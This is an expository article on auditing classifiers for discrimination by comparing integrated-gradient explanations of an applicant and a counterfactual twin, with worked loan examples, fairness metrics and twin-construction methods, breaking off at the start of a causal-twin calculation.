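# Comparing integrated-gradient explanations of a case and its counterfactual twin to detect discrimination in classifiers

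## Fair outcomes and fair reasoning in automated decisions

Lenders, employers and courts use classifiers to make or support decisions about people. A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into classes such as "approve" and "refuse". Auditors usually check a classifier for discrimination by comparing the decisions that different groups receive. They can also compare the explanations for a person and a counterpart of a different sex or race. To do this, they calculate how much each item in the two files raised or lowered the model's result, then check whether the two breakdowns match.

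*Explanation Difference* (Germino, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented case to show why the second comparison might matter. A man and a woman apply for a loan with files that are identical except for sex, and the model approves both. But the model counts debt more heavily against the woman, and it rewards the man mostly for income and the woman mostly for education. The two applicants therefore face different incentives, even though both got the loan. A woman who wants credit from this lender does best to avoid debt and gain qualifications, even if she earns less as a result.

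Suppose the model uses three features besides sex, each measured in standard deviations from the average applicant. Both applicants have income 2, education 2 and debt 1. For men the model computes 1.5 × income + 0.5 × education − 0.5 × debt. For women it computes 0.75 × income + 1.75 × education − 1.5 × debt.

| Contribution | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +3.0 | +1.5 |
| Education | +1.0 | +3.5 |
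| Debt | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Total (the score) | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The score is the number a classifier computes before making a decision. Here it is a logit, the natural logarithm of the model's odds for the favourable class, so 0 means even odds and 3.5 means a probability of about 97%. The model approves everyone whose score reaches a threshold. The threshold here is 0, and both applicants score well above it. Each column of contributions is an attribution vector, a list of how much each feature contributed to the score relative to a reference input called the baseline, which in the table is the average applicant.

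Sex is the protected attribute here, a characteristic that decisions may not lawfully or fairly depend on. If the lender removes it from the inputs, the model is group-blind and cannot apply different weights to men and women with the same file. It can still disadvantage a group through a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about the protected attribute. Popoola and Sheppard, in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), give the example of American zip codes, which are correlated with race because of redlining, the old practice of denying mortgages by neighbourhood.

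### Three tests of outcomes

Outcome fairness is judged by the decisions or error rates that groups receive. Here $\hat{y}$ is the decision (1 for approval), $a$ is the group, and $y$ is the true label, which in lending is whether the applicant repays.

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, asks for equal approval rates. The gap is

$$|P(\hat{y}=1 \mid a=0) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid a=1)|.$$

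Equalized odds takes account of who repays. It compares the groups' true-positive rates (TPR, the share of good borrowers whom the model approves) and their false-positive rates (FPR, the share of bad borrowers whom it approves). Popoola and Sheppard take the larger of the two differences:

$$\max(|\text{TPR}_0 - \text{TPR}_1|,\ |\text{FPR}_0 - \text{FPR}_1|).$$

*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) averages the two differences instead of taking the larger one, and treats a gap below 0.10 as fair. A model with differences of 0.12 and 0.02 therefore passes with an average of 0.07, but would fail if the larger difference were used.

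The prediction flip rate works on individuals. Each person $x$ gets a twin $\tilde{x}$ from the other group, and the rate is the share of people whose twin receives a different decision:

$$P(\hat{y}(x) \neq \hat{y}(\tilde{x})).$$

The loan example uses a flipped twin, which is a copy of the case that differs only in the protected attribute. Other methods build twins differently.

A model like the one above can pass all three tests. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply. In each group, 60 people have the file already described and 40 have a weaker one, with income −1, education −1 and debt 1. The weaker file scores −2.5 for a man and −4 for a woman, so the model refuses both. It approves 60% of each group, so the demographic parity gap is zero. If 54 of the 60 approved applicants in each group repay, and 10 of the 40 refused would have repaid, the true-positive rate is 54/64 and the false-positive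 rate is 6/36 for both men and women, so the equalized odds gap is also zero. Finally, no decision changes when the auditor flips an applicant's sex.

The clean result depends on who happened to apply. If a man and a woman each apply with income 2, education 1 and debt 3, the man scores 2.0 and gets the loan, while the woman scores −1.25 and does not. The model's weights were unequal from the start, but the outcome tests could not detect this until the weights changed an applicant's decision.

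### Where procedural fairness comes from

In machine learning, procedural fairness has come to mean fairness judged by whether a decision-maker applies the same criteria in the same way to everyone. Papers usually credit two sources in social psychology, which have less in common than citing them together suggests.

John Thibaut and Laurens Walker studied how people in legal disputes judge the procedure as well as the verdict. According to Colquitt's *Organizational Justice* (2012), they concluded in 1975 that disputants find a procedure fair when they can put their case and hope to influence the result. In 1980, Gerald Leventhal listed six criteria for fairness in how institutions allocate resources: consistency, suppression of bias, accuracy, the chance to correct errors, representation of those affected, and ethicality. Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), noted that the two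 accounts share only representation. Comparing explanations therefore rests on a principle found only in Leventhal's account, consistency. It does not address Thibaut and Walker's concern, because matching attribution vectors do not give a loan applicant any more say in the decision.

The evidence on how much people care about consistency is mixed. Tyler cites four studies in which it was the main criterion, and in one of them consistency across people mattered more than consistency over time. But in his own interviews with 652 people in Chicago who had recently dealt with the police or courts, seven considerations independently contributed to judgments of fairness, including lack of bias but not consistency. Germino and colleagues cite Thibaut and Walker's finding that people will accept an unfavourable outcome from a process they perceive as fair. All of this research concerns procedures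 that people experience, however, and a borrower does not normally see her attribution vector, so that finding supports the method only indirectly.

The first attempt to measure procedural fairness in a classifier judged it by the features it uses. *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2018) defined a classifier's process fairness as the fraction of people who think it fair to use every one of its features. For each of two tasks, predicting reoffending by criminal defendants and weapon possession among people stopped by the New York police, 200 American crowd workers judged each feature. They rated features closely related to the task, such as the current charge, as fairest, and sex and race among the least fair. Very conservative workers rated the features as fairer than very liberal workers did, and the liberal workers lowered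 their ratings much more when a feature widened the disparity between groups.

Wang and colleagues object that this definition covers a model's inputs but not how the model uses them. The loan example supports their objection. In a survey, that model would score lower because it uses sex, and a model that takes sex as an input but ignores it would get the same score.

Their replacement comes in three definitions. Definition 1 is general: a model is procedurally fair if its internal decision process is free of prejudice or preference toward individuals or groups because of their inherent or acquired characteristics. Definition 2 makes this testable for individuals. Let $\Phi(x)$ be some representation of how the model reached its result for person $x$, let $d_\Phi$ measure the distance between two such representations, and let $d_x$ measure the distance between two people's files. Individual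 procedural fairness requires

$$d_\Phi(\Phi(x^{(i)}), \Phi(x^{(j)})) \approx 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad d_x(x^{(i)}, x^{(j)}) \approx 0.$$

In other words, similar people should go through similar decision processes. Definition 3, group procedural fairness, is the same condition with $x^{(i)}$ drawn from one group and $x^{(j)}$ from the other.

Applying the formula requires deciding which files count as similar, how close to zero is close enough, and what to use as $\Phi$. Wang and colleagues call the choice of $\Phi$ the biggest challenge. They use the attribution vector, as do the other papers that compare explanations. Definitions 2 and 3 are narrower than Definition 1. For example, a model that marks down everyone in a certain postcode equally satisfies Definition 3 but may still amount to a preference for one group.

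Other authors use different criteria to match the people they compare. Germino and colleagues compare two people who differ only in the protected attribute, and require both their outcomes and their explanations to be similar. In an earlier paper, *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026), Popoola and Sheppard require explanations to stay consistent across groups among people with the same true label.

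### Four combinations

Two twins can get the same prediction or different ones, and the model can reach those predictions by the same reasoning or by different reasoning. "Reasoning" is shorthand here for the pattern of feature contributions. Popoola and Sheppard label the four combinations as regimes:

| | Same reasoning | Different reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction | Regime A: fully fair | Regime B: hidden bias |
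| Different prediction | Regime C: outcome unfair | Regime D: severely unfair |

The two approved applicants belong in Regime B. The prediction flip rate is the combined share of cases in Regimes C and D, so a Regime B case can never raise it. Tests that compare group averages can miss even the cases in Regimes C and D. If ten women are denied loans that their male twins would get, and ten men are denied loans that their female twins would get, the approval rates for women and men can still be equal.

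In Regime C, twins receive different decisions despite similar reasoning. Contributions add up to the difference between a case's score and the baseline's score, so twins with nearly equal contributions have nearly equal scores, and their decisions differ only if the threshold falls between them. Regime C can arise somewhat more easily under Popoola and Sheppard's comparison, which uses the proportions of the contributions and ignores their overall size.

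Sorting people into the table also requires a cut-off between "same" and "different" reasoning, which Popoola and Sheppard do not state. On German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 loan records, they place about 68% of people in Regime B under an ordinary neural network, and about 90% after any of three common corrections meant to even out outcomes. A looser cut-off would move some of those people into Regime A. The twins are also real people whose files differ in more than sex, and those other differences alone can produce different contributions.

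Correcting for outcomes could plausibly produce Regime B. In follow-up experiments, reported in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025), Wang and colleagues trained models on data that favoured one group while pushing the models toward equal approval rates. The models reached equal rates by favouring the other group in the decision process, which cancelled the bias in the data. Germino and colleagues also acknowledge that the model in their loan example may be correcting for existing bias in society. Regime B therefore describes how a model works, and deciding whether the unequal weighting is wrong or unlawful requires a separate argument.

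In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the fairness of a model's process usually matched the fairness of its outcomes. All nine models that they built to have an unfair process had a demographic parity gap above 0.10, and seven of the nine that they built to have a fair process stayed below 0.10. The clearest exception was a network that they trained in the ordinary way, with race among the inputs, on COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants in Florida. It passed their test of process, although the rates at which it predicted reoffending differed by 0.24 between the racial groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites this work as showing that all four combinations of fair and unfair process and outcome are possible, which is correct, and that the two kinds of fairness are "genuinely independent", which overstates the results. Fair outcomes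 are some evidence of a fair process, but an auditor who wants to know about the process has to examine it directly.

The auditor first makes a twin for the case, a counterpart from the other group who is alike in the respects that should matter. The auditor then explains both scores with integrated gradients, a method that divides a score among the features behind it. This gives one attribution vector for the case and one for the twin. The auditor compares the two vectors to see whether any feature counted differently.

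## How integrated gradients assigns credit to features

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to divide a neural network's output among its inputs. An auditor usually can't look up a single weight for an input such as income, because the network computes its score through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. Integrated gradients needs only the network's gradients, which standard machine-learning software can compute.

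### From the gradient to an attribution

The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one per feature. The slope for feature $i$, written $\partial F/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which the score $F$ changes when that feature rises slightly and all the others stay the same. For every man in the loan example, the slope for income is 1.5, because the model multiplies his income by 1.5. In a neural network, the slope can vary from one file to another.

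Multiplying each feature's value by the score's slope with respect to that feature, taken at the applicant's own file, can give too little credit to a feature whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a single-feature network whose score is $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the feature gets no credit, even though it produced the entire score. A credit-scoring model could easily behave like this, for example if years in the current job stop counting after the fifth.

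Integrated gradients avoids the problem by averaging the slope along a straight path from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. If $s_i(z)$ is the slope for feature $i$ at a point $z$, the attribution is

$$\text{IG}_i(x; x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 s_i\big(z(\alpha)\big)\, d\alpha, \qquad \text{where } z(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the position on the path, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A feature's attribution is its distance from the baseline times the average slope of the score with respect to that feature along the path. In the one-feature network with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, the full change in the score.

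Now take a score with two features, $F = x_1 \times x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 2). The score is 0 at the baseline and 6 at the input. The slope for $x_1$ is the current value of $x_2$, and vice versa. At position $\alpha$ the path has reached $(3\alpha, 2\alpha)$, so

$$\text{IG}_1 = 3\int_0^1 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 3, \qquad \text{IG}_2 = 2\int_0^1 3\alpha\, d\alpha = 3.$$

Multiplying each value by its slope at the input would have given credits of 6 and 6, which add up to twice the score being explained.

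For a real network, software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} s_i\big(z(k/m)\big).$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly non-linear translation network. Popoola and Sheppard use 32 steps, and *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on tabular data, uses 50. In the product example, the sum gives each feature $3(1 + 1/m)$, which is 3.15 with 20 steps, 3.06 with 50 and 3.01 with 300.

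An error of 5% may be harmless when someone only wants to know which features mattered most. It matters more when an auditor subtracts one attribution from another that is nearly equal, because the error can then be as large as the difference. The standard check is to add up the attributions, compare the total with the change in score, and use more steps if they disagree. Because this only checks the total, errors of opposite sign in two features can cancel out and go undetected.

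### What the axioms rule out

The check works because integrated gradients satisfies completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x; x') = F(x) - F(x').$$

Each small step along the path changes the score by an amount found by multiplying each feature's slope by the distance that feature moved, then adding the results. Adding up the changes from every step gives the full difference in score between the baseline and the applicant. Completeness rules out both unexplained remainders and double counting, such as the total of 12 for a score of 6. It also means that attributions are in the same unit as the score. If the score is a logit, a feature with an attribution of +1.5 accounts for 1.5 logits of the gap between applicant and baseline.

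Sensitivity has two parts. First, if the input and the baseline differ in just one feature and have different scores, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. This rules out the failure in the one-feature network above. Second, if the score does not depend on a feature at all, that feature must get zero attribution. Sex therefore always gets zero attribution in a group-blind model, however closely the other features correlate with it.

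Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same score for every input get the same attributions, whatever their internal structure. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass credit backwards through a network layer by layer, do not meet this requirement. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that without invariance, attributions may carry information about the architecture. Two lenders with identical scoring functions could then get different audit results because their engineers had arranged the calculation differently.

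Other paths from the baseline to the input would also satisfy these axioms, but the straight path also treats features symmetrically. If swapping two features never changes the score, and the two have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they get equal credit. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that no other single path guarantees this. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) note in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that a feature's units don't affect its attribution either. For the same scoring function, income gets the same attribution in dollars as in thousands of dollars.

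### How interactions divide the credit

In the product example, neither feature raises the score alone. With $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 0$ the score is 0, so all 6 points come from the combination, and integrated gradients splits them equally. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the general rule that, for products of powers measured from a zero baseline, each feature's share is proportional to its exponent. For $x_1 \times x_2^2$ at $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, the score is 12, of which $x_1$ gets 4 and $x_2$ gets 8.

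The split also depends on the baseline. If the baseline in the first example is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), its score is still 0 and there are still 6 points to share, but the features now get 2 and 4.

This matters for discrimination because a model that weighs features differently for men and women contains an interaction between sex and each of those features. In the previous section's loan table, sex received no credit because each applicant's baseline was an average person of the same sex. Suppose the auditor codes men as 0 and women as 1, and uses an average man as the woman's baseline instead. Sex now changes along the path, and the weights shift gradually from the men's to the women's. Her average weight on income is 1.125, halfway between 1.5 and 0.75.

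| Contribution to the woman's score | Measured from an average woman | Measured from an average man |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +1.5 | +2.25 |
| Education | +3.5 | +2.25 |
| Debt | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Sex | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Sex gets zero credit in the right-hand column even though it alters every weight in the model. Being a woman lowers this applicant's score by 1.5 points through income and 1.0 through debt, and raises it by 2.5 through education. Half of each amount is credited to sex, and those halves sum to zero. An auditor who looked only at the line for sex would see no effect. The other lines still differ between the woman and the man, but by less than before. Her income contribution is now 0.75 below his instead of 1.5 below, because half of the interaction is credited to sex.

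### An attribution is not a weight

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula into two factors, the feature's distance from its baseline value and the accumulated gradients. Only the accumulated gradients reflect how heavily the model weighs a feature. A feature at its baseline value has a distance of zero, so its attribution is zero however heavily the model weighs it.

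The loan model counts debt three times as heavily against women as against men. But if a man and a woman both have average debt, debt contributes zero to both scores, so their attributions for debt are equal. Unequal weights can also produce equal attributions when the inputs differ. For example, a weight of 0.5 on a feature 6 units from the baseline gives the same attribution, 3.0, as a weight of 1.5 on a feature 2 units away.

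Dividing a feature's attribution by its distance from the baseline gives the average slope. In a linear model, this is the weight. The man's attribution of +3.0 for an income 2 units above average gives a weight of 1.5. In a non-linear model, it is an average over one path and may differ from the slope at the applicant's file. In the one-feature network above, the average slope is 0.5 but the slope at the input is 0, so a further increase in the feature would not help. An applicant who wants to know what would raise her score therefore needs more than her attribution vector. When the distance is zero, the division is impossible and the attribution contains no information about the weight.

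The choice of baseline determines which features can receive credit. To explain a loan refusal, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on features such as age, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant can change. That is sensible for this purpose, but in a discrimination audit the same baseline would set the attribution for age to zero and could hide a heavy penalty for age.

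Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, list zeros, random noise and samples of the training data among the options for the baseline, and report no consensus on which is best. *FRInGe* (2026) notes that different baselines can produce qualitatively different explanations. One remedy it reviews is to average the attributions over many baselines drawn from the data, so that the result depends less on any one of them.

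The average case is a convenient baseline for tabular data, but it may not resemble any real case. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises this concern about climate and weather models, where the mean state of a system may never occur. The average may also not be neutral. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions account for the score itself. Popoola and Sheppard instead use the mean of people with the same true label and protected attribute, and apply it to both members of a pair. If the mean file for good borrowers in a group scores 3.0, the attributions for an applicant from that group who scores 3.5 add up to only 0.5. They show how she differs from a typical good borrower, but little about why the model approves good borrowers.

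### Why the logit and not the probability

The original paper defines the method for outputs between 0 and 1, such as probabilities. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* uses the logit instead, to avoid saturation, where large changes in an already high logit barely move the probability. The probability $p$ is an S-shaped function of the logit with slope $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at even odds but only about 0.028 at a logit of 3.5, where the two approved applicants are.

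Suppose another applicant's contributions are all twice as large as the man's, so that his logit is 7 instead of 3.5. If the output is measured as a probability and the baseline is even odds, the total divided among the features rises only from 0.471 to 0.499. An auditor working with probabilities would therefore see little difference between the two totals. This is a problem because comparing explanations is supposed to reveal differences between safely approved applicants that comparing their decisions cannot.

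If the logit is a linear function of the features, switching to probabilities shrinks every attribution by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. In a non-linear network the proportions can change too, because the probability gives more weight to the parts of the path near even odds. Using the logit does not prevent every form of saturation. Zhuo and Ge describe stretches of the path where the output hardly changes but the gradients still add noise to the attributions. This can happen inside a network whichever output the auditor chooses.

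### Yes/no features and categories

Many features in credit files are not quantities. A yes/no feature, such as having a guarantor, enters the model as 1 or 0. A category such as housing is usually one-hot encoded. Owning, renting and living rent-free each get a column, with a 1 in the column that applies to the applicant and 0 in the others. The midpoint of the straight path from a renter to an owner has 0.5 in both the renting and owning columns. The network can compute a score for this input, but the training data contain no examples like it, so they don't determine what the score should be.

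Integrated gradients can give different attributions for two models that score every possible applicant identically. Let $x_1$ be 1 for applicants with a guarantor and 0 for everyone else, let $x_2$ be income, and compare models with scores $x_1 \times x_2$ and $x_1^2 \times x_2$. The scores always match because $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$. But for an applicant with a guarantor and an income of 6, with a baseline of (0, 0), the first model's attributions are 3 for the guarantor and 3 for income, while the second's are 4 and 2. This does not violate implementation invariance, because the two functions differ at points along the path, such as where $x_1$ is 0.5.

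Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, produced the same effect in neural networks. They set the weights of 14 networks by hand, each to detect one pattern of atoms in a molecule, so they knew which atoms each network used. Integrated gradients did best of the seven methods they tested. With the more favourable of two output designs, it ranked the relevant atoms above all others in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 networks. Some of its errors occurred because gradients that appeared only partway along the path added credit to atoms with no effect on the prediction. They also built a second version of one network that made identical predictions on valid molecules but whose attributions spread to irrelevant atoms. Because they designed that version to fail, it doesn't show how often trained networks behave this way.

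In *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) studied a network that predicts Parkinson's disease partly from genetic variants with values 0, 1 or 2. The network converts each value into a learned list of numbers, called an embedding. It has no embedding for 0.5, so integrated gradients cannot run on the raw values. It can run between embeddings, but the researchers found large and variable gradients where the path crossed combinations that no one in the data had. When they routed the path through the genotypes of real people, the attributions identified influential variants more faithfully in their tests. A credit model that uses embeddings for occupation or region would face the same difficulty.

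With an average baseline, a homeowner's explanation can include a contribution from renting. If 70% of applicants own their home, 20% rent and 10% live rent-free, the baseline for housing is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and a homeowner differs from it in all three columns. Because of completeness, the auditor can add the three columns' contributions and report one figure for housing. That figure is easier to interpret, but it still depends on the classifier's scores for impossible applicants along the path.

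### How SHAP differs

SHAP is a family of methods that use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint cost. The version closest to integrated gradients is baseline Shapley. It switches features one at a time from the baseline's value to the applicant's, credits each with the resulting change in score, and averages over every possible order. In the product example, whichever feature switches second gets all 6 points, so each averages 3. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (3, 2), the two methods compare as follows:

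| Score | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \times x_2$ | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| $x_1 \times x_2^2$ | 4 and 8 | 6 and 6 |
| The smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo show in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that the two methods always agree when features contribute separately or through simple products. They found only modest differences in simulations with neural networks. They recommend baseline Shapley because it also works on models made of decision trees, whose scores move in jumps and have no usable gradient. It also handles yes/no features better. If the baseline is a real person, baseline Shapley sets the guarantor feature only to 0 or 1, so it gives 3 and 3 for both guarantor models above. But it mixes the features of two people, which can produce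 a 20-year-old with 25 years of employment, and the number of possible feature orders grows so fast that models with many features require sampling.

Another version of SHAP, which uses conditional expectations, is riskier for a fairness audit. It averages the score over people who share some of the applicant's features, instead of filling in baseline values. A feature that the model ignores can then receive credit because it is correlated with one that the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which the score depends only on $y$, yet an unused feature $x$ receives half of the 22.5 points to be shared. In the same way, sex could receive a large attribution in a group-blind model, where integrated gradients would give it zero, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model takes sex as an input.

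## What counts as a counterfactual twin

To compare two explanations, an auditor needs a second file to set beside the applicant's own. "The same applicant, but of the other sex" could describe several different files. Suppose a woman applies for a loan. She has held her job for six years, earns 30,000 dollars and owes 5,000. Her twin could be any of three men:

| | The applicant | Flipped twin | Matched twin | Causal twin |
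|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Female | Male | Male | Male |
| Years in job | 6 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Income (dollars) | 30,000 | 30,000 | 31,000 | 40,000 |
| Debt (dollars) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The flipped twin differs from her only in the entry for sex, and it shows an auditor whether changing that entry changes the model's output. The matched twin is a real man who resembles her on features the auditor chose, here income and debt. He lets the auditor check whether the model treats two people alike when they look equally creditworthy on those features. The causal twin is the man she would have been according to a causal model, which here predicts a longer job history and higher pay. The auditor uses him to find out whether her sex affected the result by any route, including through her career.

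### The flipped twin

Germino and colleagues use flipped twins in their method, Explanation Difference (EDiff). For each person, they explain the model's output once with the protected attribute set to 0 and once with it set to 1, with every other feature unchanged. They argue that any difference between the two explanations must come from the protected attribute. This is correct for integrated gradients with a single baseline, because the two inputs differ only in that attribute and the calculation is deterministic. But Germino and colleagues use FastSHAP, a neural network trained to estimate SHAP values quickly, so estimation error may account for part of the differences they report.

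Social scientists test human decision-makers in much the same way. In an audit study, researchers send employers applications that match except for a signal of race, such as the applicant's name. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that many people consider such studies a gold standard for detecting discrimination. A classifier is easier to test than an employer because the auditor can submit both versions of a file and know that nothing else changed between the two submissions.

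However, the flipped file may describe an unrealistic person. Popoola and Sheppard give the example of changing an applicant's race but not the zip code, which in a segregated city can produce a combination that rarely or never occurs. Some datasets make the problem worse. Adult Income, a set of 1994 American census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000, has a family relationship column whose values include "husband" and "wife". If the auditor flips only the sex of a married man, the twin is a woman listed as a husband. German Credit records sex and marital status in one column, so the auditor can't change the sex without also choosing a marital status for the twin. The training data contain few or no people like these twins, so a large difference in attributions may only show how the network extrapolates.

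Flipped twins have a more serious limit when the model is group-blind. The features that such a model uses are identical in the two files, so the difference in integrated-gradient attributions is exactly zero for every feature and every applicant, however heavily the model relies on proxies. An auditor could not count that zero as a pass, because it was certain before the test began. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) point out in *Counterfactual Situation Testing* that many automated decision systems may not use the protected attribute as an input.

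### The matched twin

Popoola and Sheppard avoid improbable files by using only real people as twins. Their method, Counterfactual Explanation Consistency (CEC), has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses the features to match on. Each must reflect the ability to repay, be lawful to use and not be a strong proxy for a protected attribute. Income would normally qualify, while home address would not.
2. The auditor standardises these features by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a feature in dollars would swamp one in years.
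3. The auditor splits the training data into four sets by true label and group. In lending, these could be men who repaid, men who defaulted, women who repaid and women who defaulted.
4. For each person, the auditor searches the set with the same label and the other group for the nearest neighbour on the chosen features.
5. If even the nearest neighbour is farther away than a cut-off, the auditor rejects the match and leaves that person without a twin.

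In symbols, the twin of a person $x$ with label $y$ and group $a$ is

$$\tilde{x} = x_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \underset{i:\ a_i = 1-a,\ y_i = y}{\operatorname{argmin}} \left\| x_{\mathcal{F}}^{\text{std}} - (x_i)_{\mathcal{F}}^{\text{std}} \right\|_2,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of chosen features and the double bars stand for Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences.

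Suppose the woman in the example got a loan and repaid it, and the auditor matches on income and debt. One standard deviation is 10,000 dollars for income and 4,000 for debt. The data contain three men with similar finances:

| | Income | Debt | Years in job | Repaid? | Distance from her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man A | 31,000 | 5,000 | 1 | Yes | 0.10 |
| Man B | 28,000 | 6,000 | 6 | Yes | 0.32 |
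| Man C | 30,000 | 5,000 | 6 | No | 0 |

Man C is identical to her on both features but has the wrong label, so the algorithm picks Man A. It does not use Man A's one year in the job. If the auditor also matched on years in the job, with a standard deviation of four years, Man A's distance would rise to 1.25 and Man B would become her twin.

Features outside the matching set can therefore differ by any amount. For German Credit, Popoola and Sheppard match on seven of the 20 features: the amount and duration of the loan, the instalment rate, time at the present address, age, the number of existing loans and the number of dependants. They leave out savings, credit history and length of employment, although their definition names liquid assets, length of credit history and length of employment as typical choices. They include age, although American law on credit discrimination covers age as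 well as sex. For Adult Income, they match on capital gains and losses, weekly hours and occupation, but not on education. The twin of a woman with a doctorate may therefore be a man who left school early, and this difference alone can change the attributions. Popoola and Sheppard do not report the cut-off they used or how many people it left without a twin.

Letting the other features differ also makes matched twins useful for testing a group-blind model. If women tend to live in districts that the model scores lower, many of them will have twins in higher-scoring districts, and the contributions from postcode will differ. A woman's twin may live elsewhere by chance, so the auditor needs to see the same pattern across many pairs. Even then, the pattern does not show what would have happened to any of the women had they been men, and Popoola and Sheppard say they do not claim causal validity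 for their twins.

### Matching on who repaid

Popoola and Sheppard match on the label so that both people carry the same actual credit risk. They intend this to prevent the explanations from differing because one person is a worse borrower. But a lender only finds out whether people repay if it lends to them, a problem known as selective labels. They acknowledge this as a limitation of all credit modelling, but it can distort their choice of twins in particular.

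Suppose a lender used to approve men who scored above 0 but women only if they scored above 1. Its repayment records include men who scored between 0 and 1 but not the women in that range, whom it refused because of their sex. Those men therefore have no close female counterparts in the data.

The auditor could keep the refused applicants by using the lender's past decision as the label. Popoola and Sheppard give loan approval as an example of a label in their notation. But if this lender refused a woman who scored 0.5, her twin must come from the refused men, who all scored 0 or less. The men with files like hers got loans, so matching on the label excludes the comparison that would expose the lender's double standard.

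The method also can't find a twin for a new applicant, since nobody yet knows whether she will repay. It can only examine how a model treats people whose outcomes are already recorded.

### Matching without labels, and synthetic twins

Wang and colleagues use a simpler procedure for their measure, GPF_FAE. They draw 50 people at random from one group and pair each with their nearest neighbour in the other group. They then repeat this starting from the second group, which gives 100 pairs and keeps both groups represented. They measure distance across all the features, ignore the true label and accept the nearest neighbour however far away it is.

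Matching on everything prevents the auditor from leaving out an important feature, but it also tends to give twins similar values on proxies. A woman's twin will probably come from a district like hers, so a model that penalises her district may penalise his too. Wang and colleagues also replace categories with numbers before measuring distance, so occupation 3 counts as closer to occupation 4 than to occupation 9, even if the numbering is arbitrary.

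This kind of matching works poorly when there are few records to choose from. On German Credit, Wang and colleagues trained a network on 15 features that have little correlation with sex, and treated it as fair by construction. When they searched 200 test records for 100 pairs, the average distance within a pair was 2.77 and their measure was 0.525, where values near 1 mean that they could not detect a difference between the two groups' explanations. Comparable networks on the other eight datasets all reached at least 0.94. Searching all 1,000 German records reduced the average distance to 2.33 and raised the measure to 0.708. The model was the same both times, so the improvement came from better twins. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing from at least 1,000 records.

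For smaller datasets, Wang and colleagues generate synthetic twins. They fit a kernel density estimate, a smooth model of how the files are distributed, to the other group. They then draw between 100 and 2,000 artificial files from it and keep the one nearest to the original case. On German Credit, this gave more accurate results than real matches did, and drawing more candidates helped only slightly. But sampling from a kernel density estimate amounts to picking a real file and adding random noise to each feature, so a synthetic twin can have a fractional count, such as 0.9 guarantors, unless the auditor rounds the results. They advise using real people whenever there are enough.

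### The causal twin

A flipped twin keeps the applicant's job and income. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, object that sex influences job opportunities, so a person's counterpart of the other sex would probably not have the same income. Causal twins account for such effects.

The idea comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They call a decision counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. They use a causal model to work out what else about her would have been different. The model consists of observed features, unobserved background factors, and an equation for each feature that computes it from its causes.

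For the woman in the example, let $a$ be 1 for women and 0 for men, and suppose these equations are correct, with income in thousands of dollars:

$$\text{years} = 10 - 3a + u_1, \qquad \text{income} = 20 + 2 \times \text{years} - 4a + u_2.$$

Being a woman shortens the job history by three years and lowers pay by 4,000 dollars for the same length of service. The background factors $u_1$ and $u_2$ stand for everything else that affects a person's career and pay. Kusner and colleagues suggest that such an effect could arise, for example, when a prejudiced employer turns down a qualified applicant from one group but would have hired the same person from another.

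The calculation has three steps:

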